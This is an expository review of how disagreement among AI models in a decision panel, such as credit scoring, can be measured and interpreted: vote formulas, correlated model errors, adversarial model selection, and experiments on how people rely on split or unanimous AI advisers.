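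***H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)**

It is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. One can calculate it for the average score, or calculate it for each model and then take the average. The gap between the two results measures how much the models disagree:

**uncertainty of the average score = average uncertainty of the models + disagreement**

| | First applicant | Second applicant |
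|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.95, 0.60, 0.25 |
| Average score | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Uncertainty of the average score | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Uncertainty of each model | 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 bits | 0.29, 0.97, 0.81 bits |
| Average uncertainty of the models | 0.97 bits | 0.69 bits |
| Disagreement | 0 bits | 0.28 bits |

For the first applicant, all the uncertainty is within the individual models. Each gives a probability close to 50%, and learning which model to believe would not reduce the officer's uncertainty. For the second applicant, 0.28 of the 0.97 bits of uncertainty come from not knowing which model to believe. If exactly one of the three models is right about him, and each is equally likely to be right, learning which one is right would remove those 0.28 bits on average.

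That interpretation assumes that the panel includes the right model, because disagreement doesn't reveal errors that all the models share. Three models trained on the same incomplete records may all assign a risk of 0.60 to an applicant whose true risk is 0.20. The calculation then shows no disagreement, although the bank knows less about this applicant than about most others.

### When the split adds something to the score

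A reader who sees the scores 0.95, 0.60 and 0.25 can work out their average, but can't recover the scores from the average alone. Similarly, no score that a bank computes from the models' outputs can contain more information about the applicant than the outputs do, however sophisticated the method. An ideal reader would therefore decide at least as well with the outputs as with the score.

She doesn't necessarily decide better either. To decide whether to grant a loan, she only needs to compare the probability of default with her threshold. Suppose 60% of applicants with an average score of 0.60 default, whether the models agree or split. She should refuse all of these applicants if her threshold is 50%, and approve them all if it is 70%. If she knows nothing else about them, the split can't change her decision.

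This condition is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose 200 applicants have an average score of 0.60 and 120 of them default, so the score is calibrated. The models agree about 100 of these applicants, of whom 45 default, and disagree about the other 100, of whom 75 default. An officer who refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 50%, and who sees only the score, refuses all 200 and wrongly turns away 80 people who would have repaid. If she also sees whether the models agree, she approves the first group and refuses the second. She then makes 70 mistakes, because 45 of the loans she approves default and 25 of the people she refuses would have repaid.

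The bank could get the same improvement without showing the officer the split, by correcting the score to 45% for the first group and 75% for the second. A badly calibrated score is therefore a reason to use the disagreement, but the bank needs to show it to her only if it lacks the records to correct the score or hasn't yet done so.

Her own knowledge is a better reason. Suppose the second applicant is self-employed, and she knows that the model that gave him 0.25 was trained on data from a lender with many self-employed customers, while the other two models' training data included hardly any. She then has grounds to put his risk nearer 25% and approve the loan. With only the average, she would have refused him. No formula applied to the three outputs could have made this correction, because the outputs don't include the fact that justifies it.

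A test of language models on Colombian law shows how much such knowledge could help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models chose the right answer to 98.4% of the multiple-choice questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. A Colombian lawyer who saw all the models' answers might have recognised the right one when the majority was wrong. The 98.4% figure overstates what the models know, though, because with 15 models and a few options, some model will often be right by luck.

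A split can also help show whether more information is worth getting. Suppose that a default and a wrong refusal each cost €8,000, so the threshold is 50%, and that a phone call would reveal which of the three models is right about an applicant. If the officer refuses the second applicant without calling, the expected cost is 0.4 × €8,000 = €3,200. If she calls, she refuses him when the true risk is 0.95 or 0.60 and approves him when it is 0.25. The expected costs are then €400, €3,200 and €2,000 respectively, or about €1,870 on average, so the call is worth up to about €1,330. The same call is worth nothing for the first applicant, because all three models estimate his risk at 0.60 and she would refuse him whichever one is right.

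Few phone calls are that informative, and a call might turn up something about the first applicant that none of the models had. But both applicants have the same single score, so it gives her no reason to call one before the other. Knowing that the models disagree may be quite useful to an overseer who can postpone a decision or ask for documents, but it is of little use to one who can only accept or reject.

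Disagreement between models also matters for reasons other than accuracy. Marx and colleagues argue that people whose predictions depend on the choice of model should be able to contest them. An applicant refused by a bank might reasonably want to know that only two of three equally good models would have refused him, even if refusal was the bank's best guess.

### Reading a vote

Many panels give verdicts without probabilities. Suppose that eight of 14 advisers recommend refusing a loan and six recommend granting it. Assume that each adviser is right with the same probability *p*, whichever answer is correct, and that they err independently.

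If refusing is right, then eight advisers were right and six were wrong, and the probability of that exact pattern of votes is *p*⁸(1 − *p*)⁶. If granting is right, the probability of the same pattern is *p*⁶(1 − *p*)⁸. Dividing the first by the second leaves (*p*/(1 − *p*))². Six votes on one side have cancelled six on the other, and only the margin of two remains. If nothing else favours either answer, then for any margin *m*:

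**odds that the majority is right = (*p* / (1 − *p*))ᵐ**

With *p* = 0.7, the odds from one vote are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. For any vote with a margin of two, such as 2–0, the odds are 5.44, so the majority is right with probability 0.845. A vote of 8–7 gives 0.7, the same probability the officer would get from asking one adviser.

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) uses this formula to distinguish the chance that a majority is right before anyone sees the votes from the chance once the split is known. For such a panel of 14, the chance is 93.8% before the votes are seen and 84.5% after an 8–6 vote. An overseer is therefore right to trust the panel less after a narrow vote, but a researcher who scored every rejection of a correct majority as under-reliance would count this against her.

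She also has to allow for what she knew before the vote. If only 20% of applicants default, the odds of default start at 0.25. When eight advisers predict default and six predict repayment, those odds are multiplied by 5.44 to give 1.36, which is a default probability of about 58%. If the vote goes 8–6 the other way, the probability of repayment is about 96%.

The percentage of advisers in the majority is a poor guide to how likely the majority is to be right. An 8–6 vote, which is 57% to 43%, is as strong evidence as a unanimous 2–0 vote. A 57–43 vote among 100 advisers has about the same percentage split as the 8–6 vote, but its margin is 14, and the formula puts the odds that the majority is right at more than 100,000 to one. Nobody should believe those odds for 100 real models, because they depend heavily on the assumption that the advisers are independent.

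### Why even a good panel usually splits

The Marquis de Condorcet proved in the eighteenth century that if independent voters are each right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. Sasahara and colleagues point out that a growing panel also becomes almost certain to look divided. They define "visible dissent" as at least two votes on each side. They exclude lone dissenters because a single adviser's mistake could explain one dissenting vote, and because psychological research suggests that a lone dissenter affects people differently than a minority of two or more.

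Visible dissent occurs unless the panel is unanimous or has exactly one dissenter. For *K* advisers, with *q* = 1 − *p*, its probability is:

***P*(visible dissent) = 1 − *q*ᴷ⁻¹(*Kp* + *q*) − *p*ᴷ⁻¹(*Kq* + *p*)**

The two subtracted terms are the chances that at most one adviser is right and that at most one is wrong. Even very good panels often split. If twenty advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, but there is visible dissent in about 61%.

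The advisers' accuracy determines whether the chance of a right majority or the chance of visible dissent grows faster as the panel grows. In a large panel, each extra adviser multiplies the chance of near-agreement by about *p*, the accuracy, and the chance of a wrong majority by about 2√(*pq*), where *q* = 1 − *p*. The two factors are equal when *p* = 4/5. Below 4/5, the chance of near-agreement shrinks faster than the chance of a wrong majority, so at some panel size visible dissent becomes at least as likely as a right majority. This never happens at an accuracy of 4/5 or above.

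| Accuracy of each adviser | Panel size at which dissent first catches up | Visible dissent at that size | Right majority at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | 72.6% | 68.3% |
| 0.7 | 14 | 95.3% | 93.8% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 99.88% | 99.87% |

Nothing changes abruptly for the overseer at the boundary of 14 advisers, and the majority keeps getting more reliable beyond it. The two events also overlap, and with 14 advisers at 0.7, both happen in 89% of cases. Sasahara and colleagues offer these panel sizes as places to test different displays. Their paper is purely theoretical and contains no data on users, so it does not show how they react to a split.

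When those 14 advisers visibly disagree, the majority is right about 93.5% of the time, almost the same as the 93.8% for all cases. A warning shown whenever they disagreed would appear nearly always and give the officer almost no information. She would need to see the margin of the vote to learn anything from the disagreement.

The result assumes that the question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that the advisers are independent, equally accurate and better than chance. The limit of 4/5 also depends on counting dissent as a fixed number of votes. If dissent means a fixed fraction of the panel, the limit is lower. The exact panel sizes depend on how one treats ties, and counting every tie as a failure reduces the 14 to 10.

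Apart from independence, the most fragile assumption is that all cases are equally hard. Sasahara and colleagues compare a set of cases on which every adviser has an accuracy of 0.7 with an equal mixture of cases at 0.51 and 0.89, which has the same average. With 14 advisers, visible dissent is more likely than a right majority in the uniform set but less likely in the mixture (73% against 76%). A bank that knows only its models' average accuracy therefore can't work out the number of models at which this order switches.

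Repeated runs of one model, a common kind of panel, do meet the independence assumption. If a bank asks one language model the same question 14 times under the same settings, the answers are independent draws from the same distribution. But the accuracy in the formula is then the model's accuracy on that particular applicant. If it is below one half, because the model misreads this kind of file, each extra run makes the majority more likely to be wrong. This can't be detected from the pattern of votes, because a model with an accuracy of 0.3 on a case splits exactly as often as one with 0.7.

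### When models share their mistakes

Different models tend to make errors on the same cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one collection of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random guessing among the wrong options. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

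Their study also has the data closest to a high-risk use. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the same pairs themselves for comparison. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65. An "error" here is a difference from a single, subjective human rating, so part of the correlation may reflect a defensible view that the models shared and the human rater didn't. In a simulation, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably weak enough that any sensible method would reject them.

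The way one counts shared errors matters to an overseer. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10 cases out of 100. On 6 cases both are wrong, and on 5 of those they give the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues divide those 5 cases by the 6 in which both models are wrong, which gives 83%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides them by the 14 in which at least one model is wrong, which gives 36%. The second figure is the share of cases with an error in which the overseer would see two matching answers and no sign of a problem.

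#### How many opinions a panel is worth

A standard formula converts the average correlation between errors, *r*, into an effective number of independent advisers for a panel of *n*:

**effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)**

The panel counts as one adviser per model when *r* is 0 and as a single adviser when *r* is 1. In between, the effective number of advisers stays below 1/*r*, however many models are added.

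Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. If the models had made the same kind of errors independently, the majority would have been right on about 94%.

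Using only one model from each company didn't help, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. People had disagreed about many of these items, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But the effective number was about 2 again when the models had to pick the better of two chatbot answers, where the right choice was clearer.

Newer models are more accurate, and their remaining errors overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of chatbot answers. Each model chose correctly 91 to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The three models, from rival companies, were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Difficulty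 doesn't seem to explain the correlation among leading models, which barely changed on this dataset when the researchers adjusted for how hard weaker models found each pair.

Adding five small open-weight models, whose mistakes were different, to six leading ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the six leading models and 93.3% for the three newest alone. On a second dataset, about answer safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate. So variety among models doesn't guarantee a better vote, and Hossain and colleagues warn against using the effective number to predict a majority's accuracy. An overseer who could see which models disagreed might still get more from the mixed panel, since a weak model's independent objection can draw attention to something the strong ones all missed, though its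 objections would also be wrong quite often.

#### Unanimous and wrong

Shared errors change both the disagreement the officer sees and what that disagreement means. Sasahara and colleagues simulated panels of 14 advisers with an accuracy of 0.7, in which a common influence pushed all of them towards right or wrong answers together.

| Strength of the common influence | Visible dissent | All 14 wrong |
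|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 1 case in 20 million |
| 0.2 | 82.5% | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 63% | about 1 in 66 |

The panel agrees more often as the influence grows, and its agreement becomes less trustworthy. Not every kind of correlation need have this effect. Sasahara and colleagues also describe a panel of four that is all right half the time, tied 2–2 in 40% of cases and all wrong in 10%. Its members' errors are positively correlated, yet it ties more often than an independent panel would (40% against 26%). Hossain and colleagues report that when errors are concentrated in a small group of models, the measured correlation can fall even as the majority becomes less reliable. The officer therefore needs more than a single correlation figure to interpret a vote.

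An overseer can learn more from a record of how often each pattern of votes was right. In Kohli's record for nine models, all nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. If the models had made errors independently, they would have been right on about 99.98%. When at least one model dissented, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time.

A split is much more informative here than in the theoretical model, where it hardly affected the majority's accuracy, probably because real cases vary in difficulty. The models agree on easy cases and get them right, so a split indicates a hard one. About nine in ten of the majority's errors were on items where the models split.

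The remaining errors, about 29, were on items where all nine models gave the same wrong answer. An overseer who looked only at items where the models disagreed would never find these. On about 22 other items, all nine models were wrong but didn't all give the same answer, so she would have seen disagreement but no correct answer to choose.

The test on Colombian law has a similar pattern. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and the majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model, which scored 90.5%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* attributes this to tempting wrong options that mislead most models in the same way. Such an option might also mislead a human overseer, who would then find the panel's agreement more convincing.

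Almost all these measurements come from language models answering test questions. A bank's credit models learn from much narrower data, so the correlations may differ. But if the bank trains these models only on its own past loans, they all lack the information missing from those records, so there is little reason to expect them to be independent either.

### Who picks the panel

Some people have a stake in the panel's results, which the discussion so far has left out. A provider wants to sell its system, a bank may want its refusals to look well founded, and a rejected applicant's lawyer wants them to look unfounded. Each of them could choose models likely to give the result they want.

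Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, measured how much room such a person would have. They trained thousands of ordinary, defensible models on each of four public datasets and kept those whose prediction error was at most 1% worse than that of the best model found by a normal search. They then calculated the share of people for whom at least one of the remaining models reversed the decision. It was 4.6% in data on incomes, 12.8% for applicants for home-equity credit, 38.4% for defendants in the COMPAS data and 48.5% for customers of a German bank. The last figure is based on only 200 people. When the models also had to pass other tests, including calibration and fairness, the two credit figures fell to 9.3% and 35.0%.

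An auditor who inspects the chosen model may find nothing wrong with it, since its developer trained it properly and it performs as described. She would be suspicious if she knew how many other models the developer tried and discarded, but the developer doesn't have to mention them.

Chou and colleagues studied the choice of a single model, but a panel offers further opportunities. Suppose one model recommends refusing an applicant and two recommend granting the loan. If all three are independent and 70% accurate, the chance that refusal is right is 30%. If the provider adds three near-copies of the first model, the vote becomes 4–2 for refusal. An officer who applied the vote formula would then put that chance at 84.5%, although the panel has no new information.

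A provider could also remove most disagreement by choosing a second model that rarely differs from the first, so that nearly every name would have two matching scores beside it. Even a provider with no wish to deceive has a commercial incentive to do this, because each disagreement takes up someone's time.

The applicant's lawyer would search for a model that disagrees with the decision. For 44% of COMPAS defendants, some model that performs nearly as well as the best one disagrees with it, so producing such a model after the fact proves very little about the defendant. The same disagreement would be stronger evidence if it came from a panel of models chosen before anyone saw the case, because any one model's prediction is weaker evidence the more models a person was free to try.

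For one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in court, Chou and colleagues recommend that analysts register their search for a model in advance. For systems in continuous use, they want firms to keep dated versions so that anyone who disputes a decision can examine the model that made it. A bank could apply both ideas to a panel of models by fixing the panel before assessing the first applicant, recording which candidate models it rejected and why, and logging every verdict so that nobody can later show only the convenient ones.

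Fixing a panel in advance prevents people from tailoring it to a case, but the panel could still consist of near-copies of the same model. The provider would also have to test the panel on cases with known answers and report how often the models were wrong when they agreed. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes before relying on a vote. A lender can run this kind of test fairly easily on loans that all its models approved, but usually not on applicants they all rejected.

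## How people respond when AI advisers give different verdicts

When one model recommends granting a loan and another recommends refusing it, a loan officer could treat the split like any other evidence if she knew how often each pattern of votes had been right. Usually she doesn't know this, and has only the file and her first impression to help her choose. Psychologists studied people in this position with human advisers long before AI advisers existed.

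### The judge-advisor design

In a judge-advisor experiment, a person answers a question, sees advice, and answers again. The difference between the two answers shows how far the advice moved her. With numerical answers, researchers express this as the weight she gives the advice:

**weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)**

If the officer first puts an applicant's risk at 10%, sees a model's estimate of 60% and settles on 25%, she has moved 15 of the 50 percentage points towards the model's estimate, which is a weight of 0.3. Ignoring the model would give a weight of 0, and adopting its estimate would give 1.

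A yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a loan, can't shift partway toward the advice, so researchers count how often people switch when the advice contradicts their first answer. This excludes people who already agreed with the advice, such as a loan officer who would have refused the loan anyway. But the method requires people to answer before they see the advice, and they may be slower to give up an answer once they have committed to it. Many workplaces instead show the recommendation before anyone has formed an opinion.

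### What people do with human advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, and Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, review older research on how people use advice before testing AI advisers. People usually give their own opinion too much weight and advice too little. They can recognise good advice to some extent, and use it more than bad advice.

Findings are mixed on how much weight people give to advice that is far from their own view. Lu and colleagues cite evidence that people discount such advice heavily. But *Seeking advice*, a 2016 paper by Hütter and Ache, found in three experiments that people gave more weight to distant advice and to advice backed by more advisers. Participants could collect as many opinions as they liked before revising an estimate, and they collected more when the advice was far from that estimate. An officer who can ask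 for another opinion may therefore respond differently to a score far from their own view than one who can't.

People with several advisers like to work out which one is right and follow that one, but they would usually do better by averaging. Suppose an applicant's true risk is 50% and two advisers say 40% and 64%. An officer who picks the better adviser is off by 10 points, but the average, 52%, is off by only 2. When both advisers err in the same direction, picking the better one beats averaging, but the officer rarely knows which one is better. Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people who chose among opinions seldom beat the simple average.

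People also lose confidence as their advisers disagree more. That can be sensible, since wide disagreement often indicates a hard question. But losing confidence does harm if people become confused or stop trusting advice that is still better than their own guesses.

People may trust advisers too much when the advisers all agree. In Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, people judged simple visual tasks after everyone around them had given the same wrong answer, and on average they went along with the group in 37% of trials. Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, where people assume the group knows better, from normative conformity, where they want to fit in. A loan officer has no social reason to go along with three credit models, but she might still take their agreement as proof that they are right.

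Earlier research doesn't settle how much people defer to machines. According to Tsuchiya and Baba, people conform less to robots than to humans on simple visual tasks, but conform more to robots when the task is uncertain. One study of AI panels discussing social issues found that people didn't treat agreement as a sign of reliability, but the questions had no right answer. The label "algorithm" doesn't seem to put people off. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues gave people identical advice under different labels in two studies. Participants discounted the advice less when they believed an algorithm had produced at least part of it, even after feedback showed that the algorithm made mistakes.

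### One, three or five AI advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba tested AI panels with 348 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each person judged 50 real profiles in one of three tasks, which were predicting whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year in about 1994, whether a defendant in the COMPAS data would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see a partner again. Before seeing any advice, people were right 64% of the time.

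The advisers were decision trees, simple models that reach a verdict through a series of questions about the profile. The researchers trained many trees for each task and kept the 30 to 36 that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 profiles (70%). These equally accurate trees often disagreed about individual people, which is known as predictive multiplicity. GPT-4o turned the three facts that most influenced each tree's verdict into a short explanation. Participants read the advisers' explanations one after another and had to identify the facts that each had mentioned.

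In the main study, 260 people had one, three or five advisers, in groups of 26 to 32 for each task. Accuracy in the income task was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. In the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of advisers made no significant difference in the reoffending task, and accuracy with five advisers wasn't significantly higher than with one in any task.

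The other 88 participants had three advisers with human faces, names and a conversational tone, which made no measurable difference to accuracy or reliance.

Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that panels have a best size, beyond which more advisers don't help. The result for five advisers is weak evidence for this, because the study could easily have missed a real gain of 2 or 3 percentage points from five advisers. Participants' first-answer accuracy had a standard deviation of about 7 points. If their final accuracy varied as much, a comparison between two groups of 30 would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points.

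#### How the vote changed what people did

The table shows how often people switched to the majority's verdict after first disagreeing with it.

| Task | One adviser | 3–0 | 2–1 | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54% | 84% | 44% | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 33% | 56% | 28% | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 43% | 63% | 35% | 65% | 42% | 28% |

People noticed when advisers disagreed. They followed unanimous panels most often and evenly split panels least often. In every task, people who saw a split panel of three followed it less often than people who saw a single adviser followed that adviser.

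For independent advisers of equal accuracy, only the margin of the vote matters, so 3–0 and 4–1 votes are equally strong evidence. Participants followed 4–1 votes less often than 3–0 votes in all three tasks. A single adviser, a 2–1 vote and a 3–2 vote also share a margin, and people followed them less often as the number of dissenters rose. They seem to have responded more to the share of advisers in the majority, or to the presence of dissent, than to the margin. This may have been sensible, because the advisers weren't independent and a dissenting vote probably indicated a harder case. These comparisons are between different groups of people, and the paper doesn't test the differences.

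When three advisers split two to one, people's final answers were still more accurate than their first ones in all three tasks. With five advisers, accuracy improved significantly in every task after 4–1 votes, but in none after 3–2 votes. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the 3–2 result to confusion from too many conflicting opinions, and some participants wrote that disagreement had confused them.

But participants may have had little to gain from following a 3–2 majority. When five equally good models split almost evenly, they probably can't judge the case reliably, and the majority may be hardly better than a coin toss. If so, an ideal reader would keep her own answer, as most participants did. In the income task, participants who first disagreed with a 3–2 majority switched to it 31% of the time when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. They couldn't tell correct majorities from incorrect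 ones, and the models apparently couldn't judge these cases reliably either.

#### Adopting right advice and giving up right answers

For panels of three, the paper reports separately what happened when a person's first answer conflicted with a correct majority and when it conflicted with an incorrect one.

| Task and vote | Adopted the majority's right answer | Kept their own right answer | Right in the end |
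|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 3–0 | 90% | 21% | 57% |
| Income, 2–1 | 46% | 60% | 51% |
| Reoffending, 3–0 | 54% | 42% | 53% |
| Reoffending, 2–1 | 31% | 75% | 47% |
| Dating, 3–0 | 59% | 32% | 57% |
| Dating, 2–1 | 37% | 65% | 48% |

In the income task, agreement among the advisers reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance. People who disagreed with a correct unanimous panel nearly always switched to its answer. But when they were right and a unanimous panel was wrong, they gave up their answer 79% of the time, compared with 40% when the panel had split.

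People were poor at telling right advice from wrong, whether the panel was unanimous or split. When it was unanimous, they adopted right advice 90% of the time and wrong advice 79% of the time, a difference of 11 percentage points. When it split, the difference was 6 points. In the other two tasks, people adopted wrong unanimous advice slightly more often than right unanimous advice, though chance could explain this because each person saw few such cases. The vote mostly changed how readily people accepted advice (their threshold for objecting, in signal detection terms) and did little to help them recognise which advice was wrong (their sensitivity).

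A higher threshold for objecting isn't necessarily a mistake. Compared with their behaviour after a split, people in the income task gained 44 points when the unanimous panel was right and lost 39 when it was wrong. Deferring more often therefore helps if the panel is right in more than 47% of the cases where the person initially disagreed with it.

The paper is inconsistent about whether final accuracy differed between unanimous and split panels after an initial disagreement. Its text reports no significant difference, but its results table marks the difference in the income task as significant (57% with unanimous panels, 51% with split ones). The table marks no significant difference for reoffending or dating. Accuracy was higher with unanimous panels in all three tasks, so neither version suggests that consensus made decisions worse overall.

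People's confidence also varied with the advisers' vote. In the income task, it rose from 3.90 to 4.41 on a scale from 0 to 6 after three advisers gave a unanimous verdict, and fell from 3.47 to 3.26 after they split. So a split panel could leave people more accurate but less confident. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that even one dissenter makes people more cautious, but average confidence rose very slightly after 4–1 votes in every task.

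### Did the disagreement cause any of this?

The researchers assigned the number of advisers at random, but not the votes. The trees tended to agree on easier cases, where the majority was also more accurate. So participants may have followed unanimous panels because the votes persuaded them, or because the profile made the panel's answer look plausible. In the income task, people's first answers were already accurate on the cases where all three trees agreed.

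The experiment may offer a way to separate these explanations. Each participant got a random selection of trees, so the same profile could receive a unanimous verdict for one person and a split verdict for another. Comparing those people's responses would hold case difficulty constant. The published analysis instead averages over each participant's unanimous and split cases, so it can't show how much of the change in behaviour came from seeing the votes.

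The benefit of having three advisers is also hard to interpret, because no group in the experiment saw only the majority's verdict. Participants with three advisers gained about 3 points in the income task, but they might have gained as much or more from the majority's verdict alone. A majority vote of three independent advisers, each 70% accurate, would be right 78.4% of the time. The trees learned from the same 500 cases and must have shared many errors, so their majority was probably less accurate than that, but it could still have been more accurate than a single tree.

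Reading three explanations may have helped too. Participants had to identify the facts behind each verdict, so those with more advisers spent more effort on the profile. A bank that showed only the three verdicts, as coloured lights without explanations, might not get the same result.

Tsuchiya and Baba argue that conformity explains part of the response to unanimous panels. Some participants wrote that they felt they had to go along with the majority, while others described using the vote as a statistical signal. People who felt more pressure from the AI switched more often in one of the six groups with standard multi-adviser panels, and people who thought the AI more intelligent switched more often in two. But the researchers calculated 18 such correlations across the nine groups in the main study, and about one would be significant by chance alone. It is difficult to tell whether a given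 person was yielding to pressure or using the vote as evidence, because both lead to the same switch.

### A second opinion on every case

Lu and colleagues studied a smaller panel, an AI and one other adviser, in three experiments with American crowd workers. Participants judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with recommendations from an AI that was correct on 15 of them. They saw the AI's recommendation before giving any answer of their own, because much AI-assisted work happens that way. The measure of over-reliance therefore includes cases where a person would have made the same mistake without the AI.

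The second opinions came from workers who had earlier judged the reviews without AI. The researchers chose three who often agreed with the AI, three who agreed about half the time and three who seldom agreed. In the first experiment, 428 people saw either the AI alone or the AI with an opinion from one of these groups.

All three sets of second opinions reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance, and the changes were largest when the workers seldom agreed with the AI. When the workers agreed with it most often, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. Overall accuracy didn't change significantly.

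Over-reliance fell by more than under-reliance rose, but accuracy didn't improve because the AI was right in 75% of cases. The team-accuracy formula gives a change of 0.25 × 12 − 0.75 × 6, or about −1.5 points. With these effects, a second opinion would improve decisions only if the AI were less than about two-thirds accurate. If people responded in the same way to an AI with 90% accuracy, the second opinion would lower their accuracy by about 4 points.

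#### What the objections were worth

A second adviser's objection can mean very different things depending on how accurate that adviser is. Lu and colleagues report how often each set of workers agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong, which is enough to work out what an ideal reader would have learned.

| Second opinions | Agreed with the AI | Accuracy of the second opinions | AI right when they agreed | AI right when they disagreed |
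|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 77% | 72% | 80% | 57% |
| Medium agreement | 50% | 52% | 77% | 73% |
| Low agreement | 30% | 42% | 78% | 74% |

Only the high-agreement workers gave useful opinions. The medium-agreement group was about as accurate as a coin toss, and the low-agreement group was worse. Even when a high-agreement worker objected, the AI was more likely to be right. A reader who knew these figures and had no view of her own would have followed the AI every time.

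Participants didn't know the figures, and reacted strongly to every kind of objection. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical participant judging a typical review followed right advice 87% of the time without a second opinion, but 67% when a high-agreement worker objected. For wrong advice, the rates were 79% and 55%. These objections therefore reduced reliance on right advice almost as much as on wrong advice. Objections from the other two groups had roughly similar effects, although they contained almost no information.

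When the second opinion agreed with the AI, people didn't follow the AI more. If anything, they followed it slightly less, which differs from the effect of unanimous panels in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment. In Mishra and colleagues' study, used-car buyers saw one verdict based on photographs and another based on specifications. They followed the AI more often when the two verdicts agreed, but seeing a disagreement didn't change their decisions. These studies used different tasks and displays, so designers can't assume that people will always react to agreement or disagreement in the same way.

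In a second experiment, with 516 people, researchers told some participants that the second opinion came from another worker and others that it came from another AI. The label had no significant effect on reliance. Under-reliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions. Accuracy fell significantly in two, one with high-agreement opinions labelled as AI and one with low-agreement opinions labelled as human. The opinions labelled as AI actually came from people, so nobody in these experiments saw two real models disagree.

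The participants also spent only about 5 to 8 seconds on a review of nearly 300 words, which isn't long enough to read it. They may have decided mainly by comparing two labels. A loan officer with time to study a file might treat an objection as a reason to look again, but one with many files to clear that day might not.

### A second opinion on request

Always showing the second opinion produced many objections to correct advice. In their third experiment, Lu and colleagues instead gave some participants a button to request one when they wanted it, which could help if people have some idea which recommendations are wrong. Of the 336 participants, some had no button, some could request high-agreement opinions, and the rest could request low-agreement opinions.

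Only about a third of the people with the button ever used it. Counting those who never used it, people with the button followed the AI less and under-relied on it more than people without it, but their over-reliance wasn't significantly lower. Since most of them never saw a second opinion, having the button may itself have led people to think the AI needed checking.

The results were more encouraging for the 31 people who asked for at least one high-agreement opinion. The researchers matched each of them with someone of similar age, education and other characteristics in the group without a button. Over-reliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% among their matches. Under-reliance didn't rise significantly, and was about 20% in both groups according to the published figures. Accuracy was 73% and 69% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

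When the researchers did the same for 44 people who had asked for low-agreement opinions, over-reliance fell but under-reliance rose. So the quality of the second adviser seems to matter even when people choose when to consult it. The high-agreement workers were also much more accurate than the others, and the experiment can't separate the effects of accuracy and agreement with the AI. An adviser who repeated the AI's mistakes and objected only when the AI was right would be useless, even though they would often agree with it.

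The result for the 31 people needs confirmation, because the researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance, and people who choose to ask for help may differ from those who don't in ways that matching can't remove. The 31 requested opinions only slightly more often on reviews the AI had got wrong (51%) than on those it had got right (47%), and the difference was not quite significant even when combined with the low-agreement group's. If there is a real benefit, it probably doesn't come mainly from asking about the reviews the AI got wrong.

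### A visible split or a calibrated score

None of these experiments shows whether a split informs people better than a single score would. Tsuchiya and Baba compared several verdicts with one tree's, and Lu and colleagues compared two opinions with one. Participants with more advisers therefore received more information as well as a different display. To isolate the effect of the display, an experiment would have to show some people the separate verdicts and others a calibrated score computed from the same models. Searches of preprints found no such experiment, although one may exist in work they didn't cover.

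The closest study is *One Versus Many* (Taudien, Schiffels and colleagues, 2024), which gave 192 people the prediction of an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are combined into one. Some people saw only the combined prediction, while others also saw the individual predictions behind it. Those who saw the individual predictions gave the ensemble more weight, which is an improvement only for people who would otherwise have given it too little. The study covers only half of the comparison, because a combined prediction isn't necessarily a calibrated score.

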